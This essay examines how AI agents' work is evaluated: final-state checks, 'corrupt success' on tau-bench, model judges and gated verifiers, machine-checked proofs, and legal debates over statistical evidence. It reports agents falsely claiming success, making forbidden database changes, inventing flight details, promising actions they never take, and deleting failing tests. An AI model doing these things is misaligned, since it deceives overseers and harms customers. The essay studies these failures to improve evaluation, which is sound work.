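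It is easy to look up whether a project merged a change, but merging is another proxy for whether the agent's work was good. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 pull requests from agents and found that the outcome also reflects each project's workflow. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean the agent failed, and people improved some of the accepted changes before merging them.

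Merged changes may also fail to achieve their purpose. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make software faster. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the improvement on the main workload, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code. A test that compares only outputs would pass on both versions, since the slow program already gave the right answers. Such a test can show that the change hasn't broken anything, but it doesn't measure speed.

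*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and found that their odds of getting a later, verified fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects. The pull requests that later needed a fix looked nearly the same as the others when people merged them. A later fix is evidence that something was missing, but unnoticed faults don't lead to fixes.

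### What the final state leaves out

Many agents do work that program tests don't cover, such as changing a flight booking. A final-state check can assess this work without a record of the conversation, and it lets the agent reach the right state by any route.

The comparison can misjudge even the result. Zhu and colleagues recommend accepting every final state that a successful agent could leave, because otherwise the check rejects valid alternatives. They also recommend checking data that the task should not affect. An agent asked to cancel an order might also delete the customer's address, and a comparison of orders alone would miss that. Finally, the required state should be complex enough that an agent is unlikely to reach it by accident or by doing nothing.

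A check may also be unreliable if it looks for a trace of an action instead of the action's effect. CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, counted an attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a database log. The command could appear there even if the database had not run it, so the benchmark overstated agents' success by 32.5%.

Even a perfect comparison of final states misses much of what an agent does. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating. Only writing changes the database, so the comparison can't detect that an agent opened the wrong customer's payment details or wrongly told a customer that a refund was impossible. Writes can also cancel out. If an agent deletes every customer account and restores them from a backup ten minutes later, the final database is correct despite the ten-minute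 outage.

Cao and colleagues use the term *corrupt success* for a run that reaches the right final state but breaks a requirement along the way. They ran three models on τ-bench's airline and shop tasks, four times per task, and kept the benchmark's own measure of success, U. They then added six conditions, each worth 1 if the run met it and 0 if not:

U′ = U × (followed policy) × (described policy correctly) × (did what it claimed) × (reported data correctly) × (respected the customer's wishes) × (answered the customer's questions).

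One violation makes the whole product zero, so the success no longer counts. The last column below gives the share of the benchmark's successes that the conditions remove.

| Model and tasks | Success by the benchmark's measure | Success with all six conditions | Corrupt successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
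| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Mistral-Large-3 did better than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the shop tasks by the benchmark's measure, but worse once the conditions applied. Mistral-Large-3 often miscalculated refunds or made up flight details, while GPT-5 sometimes promised an action the customer had agreed to and then never carried it out.

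These figures depend on a model judge, GPT-5, which decided whether each run met the conditions. The researchers read all 131 airline runs that it had classified as corrupt successes and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, but this check could not reveal violations that the judge had missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which had the fewest recorded violations, and the check does not rule out leniency towards them.

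The violations also vary in seriousness. An unanswered question cancels a success just as a forbidden refund does, so the 27% to 78% is not the share of successes that did serious harm. An airline can still rely on a sound comparison of databases to check whether a booking is now correct, but it needs the record of the run to check whether the agent handled the customer properly.

The researchers also found some accidental successes. The simulated customer sometimes agreed to an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act. The final state may then be right because of a fault in the simulation.

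### Where a right answer came from

An agent can follow every rule and produce the right answer without showing the ability the task was meant to measure. In METR's study of 18 issues, for example, some agents found the human-written fix on GitHub. METR excluded those runs from its results, although the submitted code may well have worked.

Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, call the missing information *success provenance*, meaning whether the information an agent was supposed to use already supported its success, or whether the success depended on an answer it acquired during the run. Finding the answer in a document the agent opened does not show that the agent's success depended on it, because the agent might have solved the task anyway.

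They tested this dependence with an experiment on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. Each model answered the same question under three conditions. In the CLEAN condition, it had only the permitted information. In the GOLD condition, one of the sources also contained a sentence giving the correct answer. In the SHAM condition, the sentence gave a wrong answer of the same type and about the same length. The main comparison was

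P(correct | GOLD) − P(correct | SHAM).

GOLD and SHAM differ only in the answer given in the added sentence, so comparing them controls for the effect of adding a sentence. Comparing GOLD with CLEAN alone would not. Across three models and 135 questions, GOLD and SHAM scores differed by 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points, so they depended heavily on which answer the researchers had supplied. This difference combines the help from a correct answer with the harm from a wrong one, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

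This affected the comparison between two Qwen models. The larger model led the smaller by 5.0 points when they had only the permitted information, but scored 0.6 points lower when the correct answer was available, a difference too small to establish a reversal.

Searching for a suspicious document did not reliably identify these successes. Luo and Peng also split the planted answer between two sources, neither of which was enough alone. Planting the correct answer this way still raised scores by 11.8 and 14.6 points over planting the wrong one in the two models they tested. But a detector that searched for a single source covering both the question and the answer did worse than chance at identifying the affected runs. The models were small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters. Because the answers were planted, the experiment shows that the problem can occur and go undetected,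 but does not estimate how common it is.

An answer may also come from a model's training data. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some SWE-bench Verified problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information given. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. The model did pass the tests, but that is poor evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar project.

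In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tried to check where the answers in saved runs came from. They reran the benchmark's scoring program on the saved output, tried to trace the values in the answer to commands or input files, compared the agent's final claim with the result, and repeated the task five times. On 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, only 19 of 84 recorded passes met all four conditions. Every model had some passes in which the researchers could find no computation behind the answer.

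The other 65 passes may still have been correct. One condition is that repeated runs give similar scores, and an agent that succeeds only sometimes may have produced a good result on the recorded run. Tracing values can also mislead, because if an agent makes up a number and prints it with a program, the number can look as if the program calculated it.

How much it matters where a solution came from depends on the judged quantity. A company that needs a fault repaired may not care whether the agent worked out the repair or found it online, as long as the repair works and the company has the right to use it. But someone deciding whether to give the agent unfamiliar work needs to know, because that work may have no published solution.

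### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs, so it can establish things that no practical number of tests can. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, people or AI models write both a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small part of the software, the *kernel*, checks that every step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules. When the question is only whether the formal statement follows, the measured and judged quantities are about as close as they can be in complex work. The kernel's result doesn't depend on whether the author was a mathematician or an AI model, or found the proof by luck.

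The result can still be wrong if the kernel contains a bug, or if an author adds an unjustified axiom or leaves a placeholder where part of the proof should be. Lean can list the axioms and placeholders a theorem depends on, so a reviewer can check for these quickly.

Someone must judge separately whether the formal statement expresses what people meant. Suppose an agent proves that, for every customer and month, the billing program charges the daily rate times the number of days in the month. If the program and the formal definition both give every month 30 days, the kernel will correctly accept the proof, even though the program is faulty. Testing the program against that specification on more dates would not reveal the mistake, because the specification contains it too.

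Formal languages also have conventions that differ from ordinary usage. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0. A statement that looks like a familiar theorem can therefore mean something else in cases its author overlooked. If a theorem's conditions contradict one another, it is also vacuously true, like the clean result for Nishio's unchanged files.

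Problem 124 on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain given numbers. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof of a formal version in Lean, and Lean accepted it. Mathematicians then noticed that this version was easier than the one in a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, because it allowed the sums to use 1 (the zeroth power of any positive number), which the 1996 version excluded.

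Lean correctly verified the proof of the formal statement, and that statement was a fair translation of the question as Erdős had worded it elsewhere. But the proof left the harder published version of the question open. Rechecking the proof could not have revealed this, because someone had to compare the two published versions.

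## Model judges: a reading of the transcript used to judge what happened

Kawazoe's guard failed partly because it could not distinguish the files that an agent had to change from those that a ticket mentioned as background. A language model that reads the ticket usually can. Some developers therefore want to remove such decisions from ordinary code entirely. One is the programmer Steve Yegge, whose open-source project Gas Town runs many coding agents at once. Its guide for contributors sets out a principle called *Zero Framework Cognition*, under which the project's code starts sessions and delivers messages, while AI agents make every decision that takes judgment. In the guide's example, contributors should not write a line of code that treats an agent as stuck after five minutes. The code should report the elapsed time, and an agent should decide what it means.

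Yegge explains the thinking behind this in O'Reilly's *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code*, an account of his public conversation with the publisher Tim O'Reilly. He relies on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that raw computation consistently beats systems built on hand-designed structure. Yegge thinks anyone who writes parsers, regular expressions or rules of thumb for something a model could handle has ignored the lesson. He makes an exception for ready-made code that saves tokens.

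This is good advice for matters of interpretation. A model that reads an agent's repeated commands can usually tell whether the agent is polling a build or pointlessly rerunning a failing test. But giving a decision to a model adds no evidence. A model that receives only the elapsed time has no more information about a silent agent than a timer has. Sutton was also writing about games such as chess and Go, whose rules determine who has won. Programs that learned those games always had exact verdicts to learn from, and their success does not show how to get such verdicts where no such rules exist.

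### What the judge reads

A model judge works only from the text, and sometimes the images, that the system gives it. For an agent's run, this is usually a transcript of the agent's messages, commands and tool outputs. An event can affect the verdict only if it left a trace in the transcript, the system passed that part to the judge, and the judge took account of it.

Some parts of a transcript are also stronger evidence than others. Suppose the billing agent's transcript contains the words "212 of 212 tests pass". They are the result of running the tests if the test program printed them, but only a claim if the agent wrote them in its final message. If a judge gives both the same weight, the agent could get a good grade just by claiming that the tests passed.

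*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes several mistakes by judges of web agents. In one case, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product from the first row but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this. Another agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then claimed success. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and passed the run. A third agent, asked to buy a box of cereal, put it in the shopping cart and stopped. The judge wrote that the agent had bought it, although the transcript contained no purchase.

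Giving the judge more material does not necessarily help. When Lù and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge and showed it a screenshot of the final page, 64.5% of the runs it passed were good. When they added a text outline of the same page, the share fell slightly, to 62.1%.

Judges also respond to features of a text that are unrelated to the judged quantity. Im lists three biases documented in earlier research. A judge with *position bias* favours one of two answers because of its place in the prompt. A judge with *verbosity bias* favours longer answers, and one with *self-preference* favours text that the same model wrote. Swapping the order of two answers and asking again will expose position bias but not the other two, because a judge with either of those will favour the same answer each time.

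### A cancelled reservation and four ways to score it

Im's judge nearly always repeated its own verdict but often disagreed with the benchmark's scoring. In one disagreement, a customer asked an airline's agent to cancel a reservation, which the policy did not allow. The agent used its cancellation tool anyway, the database recorded the change, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed the episode, but the benchmark's scoring failed it because the reservation should still have existed.

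Im also scored every episode with the same judge after adding the policy document to its prompt, and with a short program that uses no language model. The program checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. Here the task called for no change and the agent made one, so the program failed the episode and labelled it a "premature commitment". Im calls the program the boundary evaluator, but "write check" describes it better.

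Im and a colleague labelled the 120 sampled episodes without seeing any of these verdicts. They answered three questions about each episode: whether the agent handled the customer's request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the data or leave it unchanged. The answers can differ. For example, an agent that confirms the right request and then changes the wrong item follows the policy but fails on the other two questions.

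The table compares the four evaluators with the labels for the customer's request. Im estimated the percentages, which are shares of all episodes, by weighting the sample.

| Evaluator | What it observes | Agreed with the label | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's scoring | The final database and the required actions | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Write check | Whether a change was due and whether one occurred | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% |
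| Judge with the policy | The transcript and the policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Judge | The transcript | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% |

A program that passed every episode would have agreed with the labels 56.8% of the time, and the judge did barely better. The other 43.2% of episodes were bad. Bad episodes that the judge passed made up 39.9% of all episodes, so its false pass rate, in the sense used here, was about 92%. Because the sample is small, the judge's true agreement with the labels could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 69%.

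The write check also caught all 11 confirmed forbidden changes, while the judge missed almost all of them. The judge's misses are more informative than the write check's success, because the write check could hardly have missed a case. Im counted an episode among the 11 if the labellers considered the decision about the data wrong and the agent had made a change where the task called for none, and the write check looks for exactly such changes. Eleven cases is also a small sample.

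The labellers also judged the wider question of whether the agent was right to change the data. They found 53 wrong decisions, and the write check caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent needed to make a change and did, but the change had the wrong content or came at the wrong time, as when an agent moves a passenger to the wrong date.

The write check also depends on whether each task calls for a change, which a deployed service has usually not recorded. Im suggests that a service could specify this for each type of request. That would not be enough for cancellations, because an airline allows some and forbids others, depending on conditions such as the fare. Someone would have to turn those conditions into code, or have a person or a model apply them to each case.

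### Stronger judges and the policy document

The judge in the main experiment was a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the system shortened long transcripts before the judge read them. Im therefore reran the judging on the 120 labelled episodes with full transcripts and added two stronger models from the same company, each with and without the policy.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
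|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Write check | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 9 |

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better than the small judge. Its agreement with the labels on the customer's request was 73.7%, close to the write check's 76.6%. With the policy, its agreement fell to 58.0%. It caught all 11 forbidden changes, but so would a judge that failed every episode, and it failed 40 of the 55 episodes in which the agent had done everything right. Im concludes that the policy made this judge stricter but no better at telling good episodes from bad ones.

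Im tested only one basic prompt and one company's models, so a judge with different instructions might use the policy better. On the narrower question of whether the agent had followed the policy, none of the four evaluators in the main experiment was more accurate than a program that marks every episode compliant, which would have matched the labels 68.8% of the time.

### Why the gates rejected valid requests

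Im also tried to prevent forbidden changes instead of detecting them afterwards. When the agent proposed a change to the database, a *gate* sent the proposal, the policy and a digest of the conversation to a second model, the verifier. In the mildest setting, the system recorded the verifier's objection and let the change go ahead. In the strictest, the agent could revise a rejected proposal twice before the system blocked the change and ended the episode.

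Without gates, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of episodes (19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for the shop). The strictest setting did not reduce this rate significantly. In the shop episodes with GPT-4.1 as the agent, it may have done harm. By the write check's verdicts, 17 episodes that had gone right without gates went wrong with them, and only 4 changed in the other direction. This difference could be chance, given how many comparisons Im made.

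Two of the shop episodes suggest that the digest left out information the verifier needed. The digest contained only the last 20 messages, each cut off after 800 characters. If it was still longer than 6,000 characters, the system kept only the last eight messages. In one episode, the agent proposed a legitimate change to an order. The order's status appeared at character 950 of a reply from the shop's database, so the verifier never received it. The verifier rejected the proposal five times, mostly objecting that the conversation did not confirm the status, and the system blocked the change. In the other episode, the shorter digest left out the early messages in which the customer had proved their identity. The verifier objected that the customer's identity was unconfirmed, and the agent gave up.

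These objections were consistent with the digest, which left out the order's status and the customer's proof of identity, but they were wrong about the actual order and customer. The transcript judge then passed both episodes, although neither customer got the changes they were entitled to.

More replies were cut off in the shop, where 59.4% of database replies exceeded 800 characters, than in the airline, where 27.5% did. That fits the pattern, but Im traced the cause in only these two episodes and did not rerun the experiment with a repaired digest. Human reviewers also depend on the material they receive. Im found a similar fault in the two labellers' material and corrected it before they started.

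### Judges and fixed rules on web tasks

Fixed rules can do worse than a judge when they are too narrow. Lù and colleagues had six experts label 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks, then used the labels to assess 12 model judges and the benchmarks' own rules. Of the runs the rules passed, 83.8% were good, compared with 69.8% of those passed by GPT-4o, the best judge on this measure. But the rules passed only 55.9% of the good runs, while GPT-4o passed 83.1%. In one task, the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered in a full sentence that the park was Acadia, but the rule accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park" and failed the run.

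Because the rules marked so many successful runs as failures, they understated every agent's success rate, while the judge usually overstated it. On WebArena, one of the benchmarks, these errors did not cancel out in comparisons between agents.

| Agent | Success according to experts | According to the GPT-4o judge | According to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
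| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts rated GPT-4o nine points above Qwen2.5-VL, but Qwen2.5-VL scored higher under both the judge and the rules. Agreement between the two automatic methods did not ensure a correct ranking.

Those judges are old models, and later work has improved on them, largely by choosing more carefully what the model reads. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier. It first writes a list of criteria from the task description alone, because a model that has already read the run tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the screenshot takes precedence.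 A separate pass looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in the cart.

The verifier also judges how well the agent worked separately from whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but cannot get past a login page may get full marks for its work and still fail on the outcome.

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on two sets of runs that people had labelled. Each cell below gives the false pass rate and then the false fail rate for outcomes.

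| Judge and the model it used | 140 runs, labelled by in-house experts | 106 runs, labelled by outside annotators |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45%, 24% | 60%, 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10%, 44% | 28%, 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22%, 33% | 40%, 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7%, 57% | 26%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1%, 32% | 8%, 31% |

The paper's summary compares the Universal Verifier's false pass rate, which is near zero, with rates of at least 45% for WebVoyager and 22% for WebJudge. Those two earlier judges were using their original, weaker models. With GPT-5.2, their false pass rates on the in-house set fell to 10% and 7%, but they rejected many more good runs. The Universal Verifier still had the fewest false passes, but it rejected nearly a third of the good runs in both sets.

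The outside set is the better guide because the researchers had used the in-house set while developing the verifier. But the outside set's annotators worked from a list of criteria, which may have made their labels agree more with the verifier, since it scores by such a list.

In a larger comparison of nearly 3,000 runs, Rosset and colleagues had no human labels and treated the verdicts of their own Universal Verifier as correct. By that standard, the scoring methods that came with three benchmarks had false pass rates between 23% and 72%. But the Universal Verifier fails many runs that people consider good, so some of the supposed false passes were probably right.

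### Code and models can both read the wrong thing

In some settings, very simple code detects failures better than a model judge. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied runs in which the agent claims success but the database shows otherwise. In 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, no judge scored above 0.65 at detecting these false claims, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges relied on confident closing language. A small classifier that weights words by how distinctive they are scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training.

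Like the judge, the classifier reads only words, so it doesn't establish what happened in the database. It has learned which wording tends to accompany false claims in these runs, and another agent may phrase things differently. Advani therefore recommends using such detectors to choose which runs to examine, and fitting them to each setting.

Under the strict rule, only a check that measures the judged quantity may issue a verdict. The rule applies equally to code and models, because either can measure the right quantity or the wrong one.

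| | Observes what the decision is about | Observes something else |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Compares a booking in the database with the correct booking | Searches the final message for "cancelled" to decide whether a booking still exists |
| Model | Reads a letter to decide whether it tells the customer the new price | Reads a conversation to decide whether the database holds the new price |

A model can misread the letter, but the letter contains all the evidence, and a person who doubts the verdict can check it against the letter. A model that reads the conversation perfectly could still be wrong about what happened, because the conversation may not contain all the evidence.

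This qualifies Yegge's position without overturning it. A model is often the better choice for deciding what a ticket asks for or whether a policy covers a case, but code can check the record to see whether the database changed. A service could combine the two: code could retrieve the fare and the list of changes, and a model could apply the policy to them. Im did not test this combination.

The Universal Verifier is also some evidence against relying on model strength alone. It consists of about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, and simpler judges using the same model did not match it. Rosset and colleagues gave an AI research agent the code and the main design principles and asked it to write the prompts from scratch. The agent reached about 70% of the human expert's quality in 5% of the time but missed the structural decisions that had helped most. When it started from the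 expert's version, it improved that version further. A later model may need less hand-designed structure.

### When the judged quantity is a human judgment

Suppose the billing agent also writes a note to customers about the corrected January bills, and the company wants the note to be clear. No database records whether it is. The company can test part of this by giving the note to some customers and asking them how much they owe and why the amount changed. But if "clear" means that good editors would call the note clear, the judged quantity consists of people's judgments, and a model judge can only predict them.

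The company then has to decide whose judgment counts. If the head of customer service has to approve the note, the company can measure the judged quantity only by asking that person. If the standard is what editors in general think, one editor's opinion is a single sample, so the company needs to ask several. It could count the note as clear if most of them find it clear, or record the share who do.

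Disagreement among experts limits how often any judge can agree with them. Suppose a share p of a large group of editors call the note clear. The best a judge can do is give the majority's answer, and it will then agree with a randomly chosen editor with probability

max(p, 1 − p).

Two randomly chosen editors agree with each other with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If p is 0.8, a judge can agree with individual editors at most 80% of the time on such a note, while two editors agree with each other only 68% of the time. If a judge disagrees with editors more than 20% of the time, the excess is the judge's error, but the rest may only reflect differences among the editors.

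High agreement can also be empty. If editors call 90% of all notes clear, a judge that passes everything will agree with them 90% of the time. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to correct for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, the rate at which two labellers would agree if each gave the same number of passes but assigned them at random. The correction mattered for Im's labellers, who at first agreed in 65.0% of episodes on whether the agent had followed the policy. They then met and decided that a mistake the agent corrected during the conversation should not count as a violation. When they relabelled the episodes, agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell from 0.317 to 0.306. Both now called more episodes compliant, which by Im's figures raised chance agreement from about 49% to 63%.

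Rosset and colleagues report that their verifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.58 for outcomes, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators). But the verifier's errors may follow a different pattern. Annotators may be too strict on different runs, in which case a majority vote corrects many of their mistakes. If a verifier is always too strict about the same kind of run, it will repeat that mistake across the whole benchmark.

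Some disagreements come from different definitions of success. Rosset and colleagues count a run as successful if a reasonable user would consider the task done. If a user asks for a restaurant table through one booking site and the agent books it through another, they assume that most users would accept this because they mainly wanted the table. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that the experts in *AgentRewardBench* had labelled successful, and considered 8 failures by their own guidelines. No judge could match both sets of labels, however well it read the runs. A developer can remove this kind of disagreement by stating in advance whether the booking site matters.

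A judge's instructions can also change its verdict. Im cites a study by Chou in which model judges of code quality agreed only moderately with one another, and the attitude set by the prompt strongly affected their verdicts. If the words "be strict" turn a pass into a fail, the result depends on the standard the developer set, and the only way to check that standard is to compare the judge's verdicts with those of the people whose judgment counts.

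Reviewers can be swayed too. When Rosset and colleagues showed their outside annotators the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on outcomes, nearly always from success to failure. The researchers attribute this to failures the annotators had missed, though some annotators may have deferred to the verifier. Pointing out overlooked evidence should improve the labels for a factual question, such as whether the agent bought the cereal. But it can make labels for clarity less reliable, because an editor who has read a judge's explanation of a confusing sentence can no longer report how the note reads to a customer seeing it for the first time. The company should therefore collect the editors' verdicts before showing them the judge's.

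## The argument for the rule, premise by premise

Timers, similarity scores, line counts, tests and model judges all mislead people who use them to decide something they don't measure. These failures make the strict rule attractive, but they don't show that such checks should never decide whether work is good. None of the researchers and engineers discussed so far gives the full argument for that conclusion, so the version below is a reconstruction.

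1. A verdict asserts that the work has or lacks the judged quantity, J, and people act on it without looking further.
2. A check that measures something else, M, supports a claim about J only through some link between M and J.
3. The check does not observe whether that link holds in the run at hand.
4. A decision that ends scrutiny should not rest on a link that nobody has examined.

Therefore a check that measures only M should not issue verdicts about J.

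The first premise follows from the definition of a verdict. It doesn't cover decisions that make no claim about the work, such as stopping a run because it has used up its budget. The other three premises are open to objection.

### Indirect evidence

If a verdict may not depend on any link between M and J, almost no one can issue one, because every check of a complex property is indirect. To check whether a booking exists, a program queries a database and reads the reply, which will be wrong if the database returns an old copy. Intent can't be observed at all. If an agent deletes three failing tests, a developer who wants to know whether it did so to get its change accepted has to infer this from evidence such as the deletion and the agent's explanation.

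The premise is true, but it can't be a reason to reject a check. A more useful test is whether the result would have been different if the work had been bad, which applies the causal account of validity to a single run. The query's result and the agent's announcement of success are both indirect evidence. If the agent had booked the wrong flight, the query would have returned the wrong flight and the comparison would have failed, but an agent that announces success at the end of every run would have announced it anyway.

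A fail shows that the work was bad only if good work would have passed the check. A check can be reliable when it fails but not when it passes. In the report file example, a missing file shows that the work was bad, because good work would have produced one, but an agent that wrote a page of nonsense would have produced a file too.

The answer also depends on the fault in question. The April tests would have detected a wrong total for April but not for January. An agent that honestly thought the deleted tests were obsolete would have deleted them too, so the deletion doesn't reveal the agent's purpose. The developer can still see from the version history that the agent deleted tests without permission, and may reject the change for that reason alone.

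### Statistical evidence in court

Legal scholars and philosophers have long argued over a similar problem, whether a court may decide a case on statistics alone. They write about courts and knowledge, so applying their arguments to checks on agents goes beyond their work.

In *The Probable and the Provable*, Cohen (1977) imagines a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, of whom only 499 paid. There are no tickets or witnesses, and the organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. Civil courts decide on the balance of probability, and the probability that this man did not pay is 0.501, so the organisers should win. Cohen thinks this would be plainly unjust. The same reasoning would succeed against everyone else in the seats, so the organisers could collect 1,000 admissions even though 499 people had already paid. Cohen concludes that the standard of proof must use a kind of probability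 other than the mathematical one.

The problem remains even when the margin is wide. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) uses a version in which only ten of the 1,000 spectators bought tickets, and convicting a spectator on that figure alone still seems wrong. The paper also discusses a well-known case about a bus that causes harm. In one version, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies it as a Blue Bus Company bus. In the other, nobody saw the bus, but Blue Bus owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts accept the witness's evidence but usually refuse to find against the company on its market share, although the chance of a mistake is the same.

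Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. (In medicine, sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test detects.) If another company's bus had caused the harm, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still own 70% of the buses. The same difference appears outside the law. People whose lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning don't know that they have lost until they see the results. Once they read the winning numbers in a newspaper, they do know, even if a possible misprint leaves the same one-in-a-million chance that they won.

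This explains the intuition, but Enoch and colleagues deny that it justifies the courts. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children, either one that convicts only on the better kind of evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues would choose the second, because they think no philosophical merit in the evidence makes up for additional wrongful convictions. They distrust statistics for a different reason, which is that relying on them can weaken the incentive to obey the law. A man deciding whether to climb the fence can't change the share of spectators who paid. If the court will convict him on that share whatever he does, the law gives him no reason to buy a ticket. Where relying on statistics doesn't weaken incentives, they see no practical reason to reject statistical evidence.

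Pardo (2018), in *Safety vs. Sensitivity*, objects that the value of evidence depends little on sensitivity and more on *safety*, meaning how easily the finding could have been false. In an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, someone drops a rubbish bag down a chute and believes a little later that it has reached the basement. The belief is not sensitive, because the person would still hold it if the bag had caught in the chute. But bags hardly ever catch, so the belief is safe and seems perfectly good. Enoch and Spectre, in *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, accept the example and reply that they never claimed sensitivity was necessary for knowledge, only that it often matters. A check that treats an upload as complete when no error message appears is like the belief about the bag. It is acceptable if uploads almost never fail silently, even though it would miss such a failure.

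*Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics* attributes to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson the view that a verdict needs evidence with a suitable causal connection to the event. Some writers reject the intuition altogether. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, they argue that preferring witnesses to statistics is a bias, because witnesses are often unreliable and statistics should make verdicts more accurate overall. Few scholars have defended this view.

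Most proxies for the quality of an agent's work are better evidence than a market share. The agent's past success rate is the closest counterpart to a market share.

| Evidence that the billing fix is good | Would it be different if the fix were bad? |
|---|---|
| 95% of the agent's earlier fixes were good | No |
| The change is 38 lines long | Only if the fault also affects the length |
| All 212 tests pass | Yes, if the fault affects a case that the tests cover |
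| Every monthly total matches an independent calculation | Yes, unless the calculation contains the same fault |

Accepting the fix because of the agent's past success rate would mean not checking the fix. The other three pieces of evidence at least come from this run, as the witness's testimony comes from this accident. The legal puzzle therefore shows that a good record in past cases doesn't guarantee that the evidence depends on the facts of the present one. It doesn't show that proxies are useless.

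### A thousand runs and one more

Suppose a team has careful reference labels for 1,000 past runs. The 200 runs in which the agent changed fewer than ten lines were all bad, and the other 800 were all good. In run 1,001, the agent changes one line. May the system mark this run as bad without anyone looking at it?

The case for failing it is strong. No human reviewer is likely to have a perfect record over 1,000 runs. A common statistical measure of evidence also favours the line count. The *likelihood ratio* compares how often the evidence occurs when a claim is true with how often it occurs when the claim is false:

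P(short change | bad work) / P(short change | good work).

In the record, every bad run has a short change and no good run does, so the ratio could not be higher. By contrast, some writers hold that the ratio for a market share is 1, because the share is the same whichever company's bus caused the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dahlman disputes this, arguing that the ratio is well above 1 on plausible assumptions.

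But the likelihood ratio here summarises past runs, and whether it applies to run 1,001 depends on why the short changes were bad. Suppose all 1,000 tasks were to add new features that needed code in several places, and the short changes were attempts the agent had abandoned. If run 1,001 is another such task, good work would have been longer and passed the check, so the one-line change is very probably bad.

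Suppose run 1,001 is the billing fix, and the only fault is that one line uses the number 30 instead of looking up the length of the month. The right fix changes only that line. The check would fail it however good it was, just as the court would convict the spectator whether or not he had paid. Adding 10,000 more feature requests to the record would not help, because they would not show how long a good fix of this kind is.

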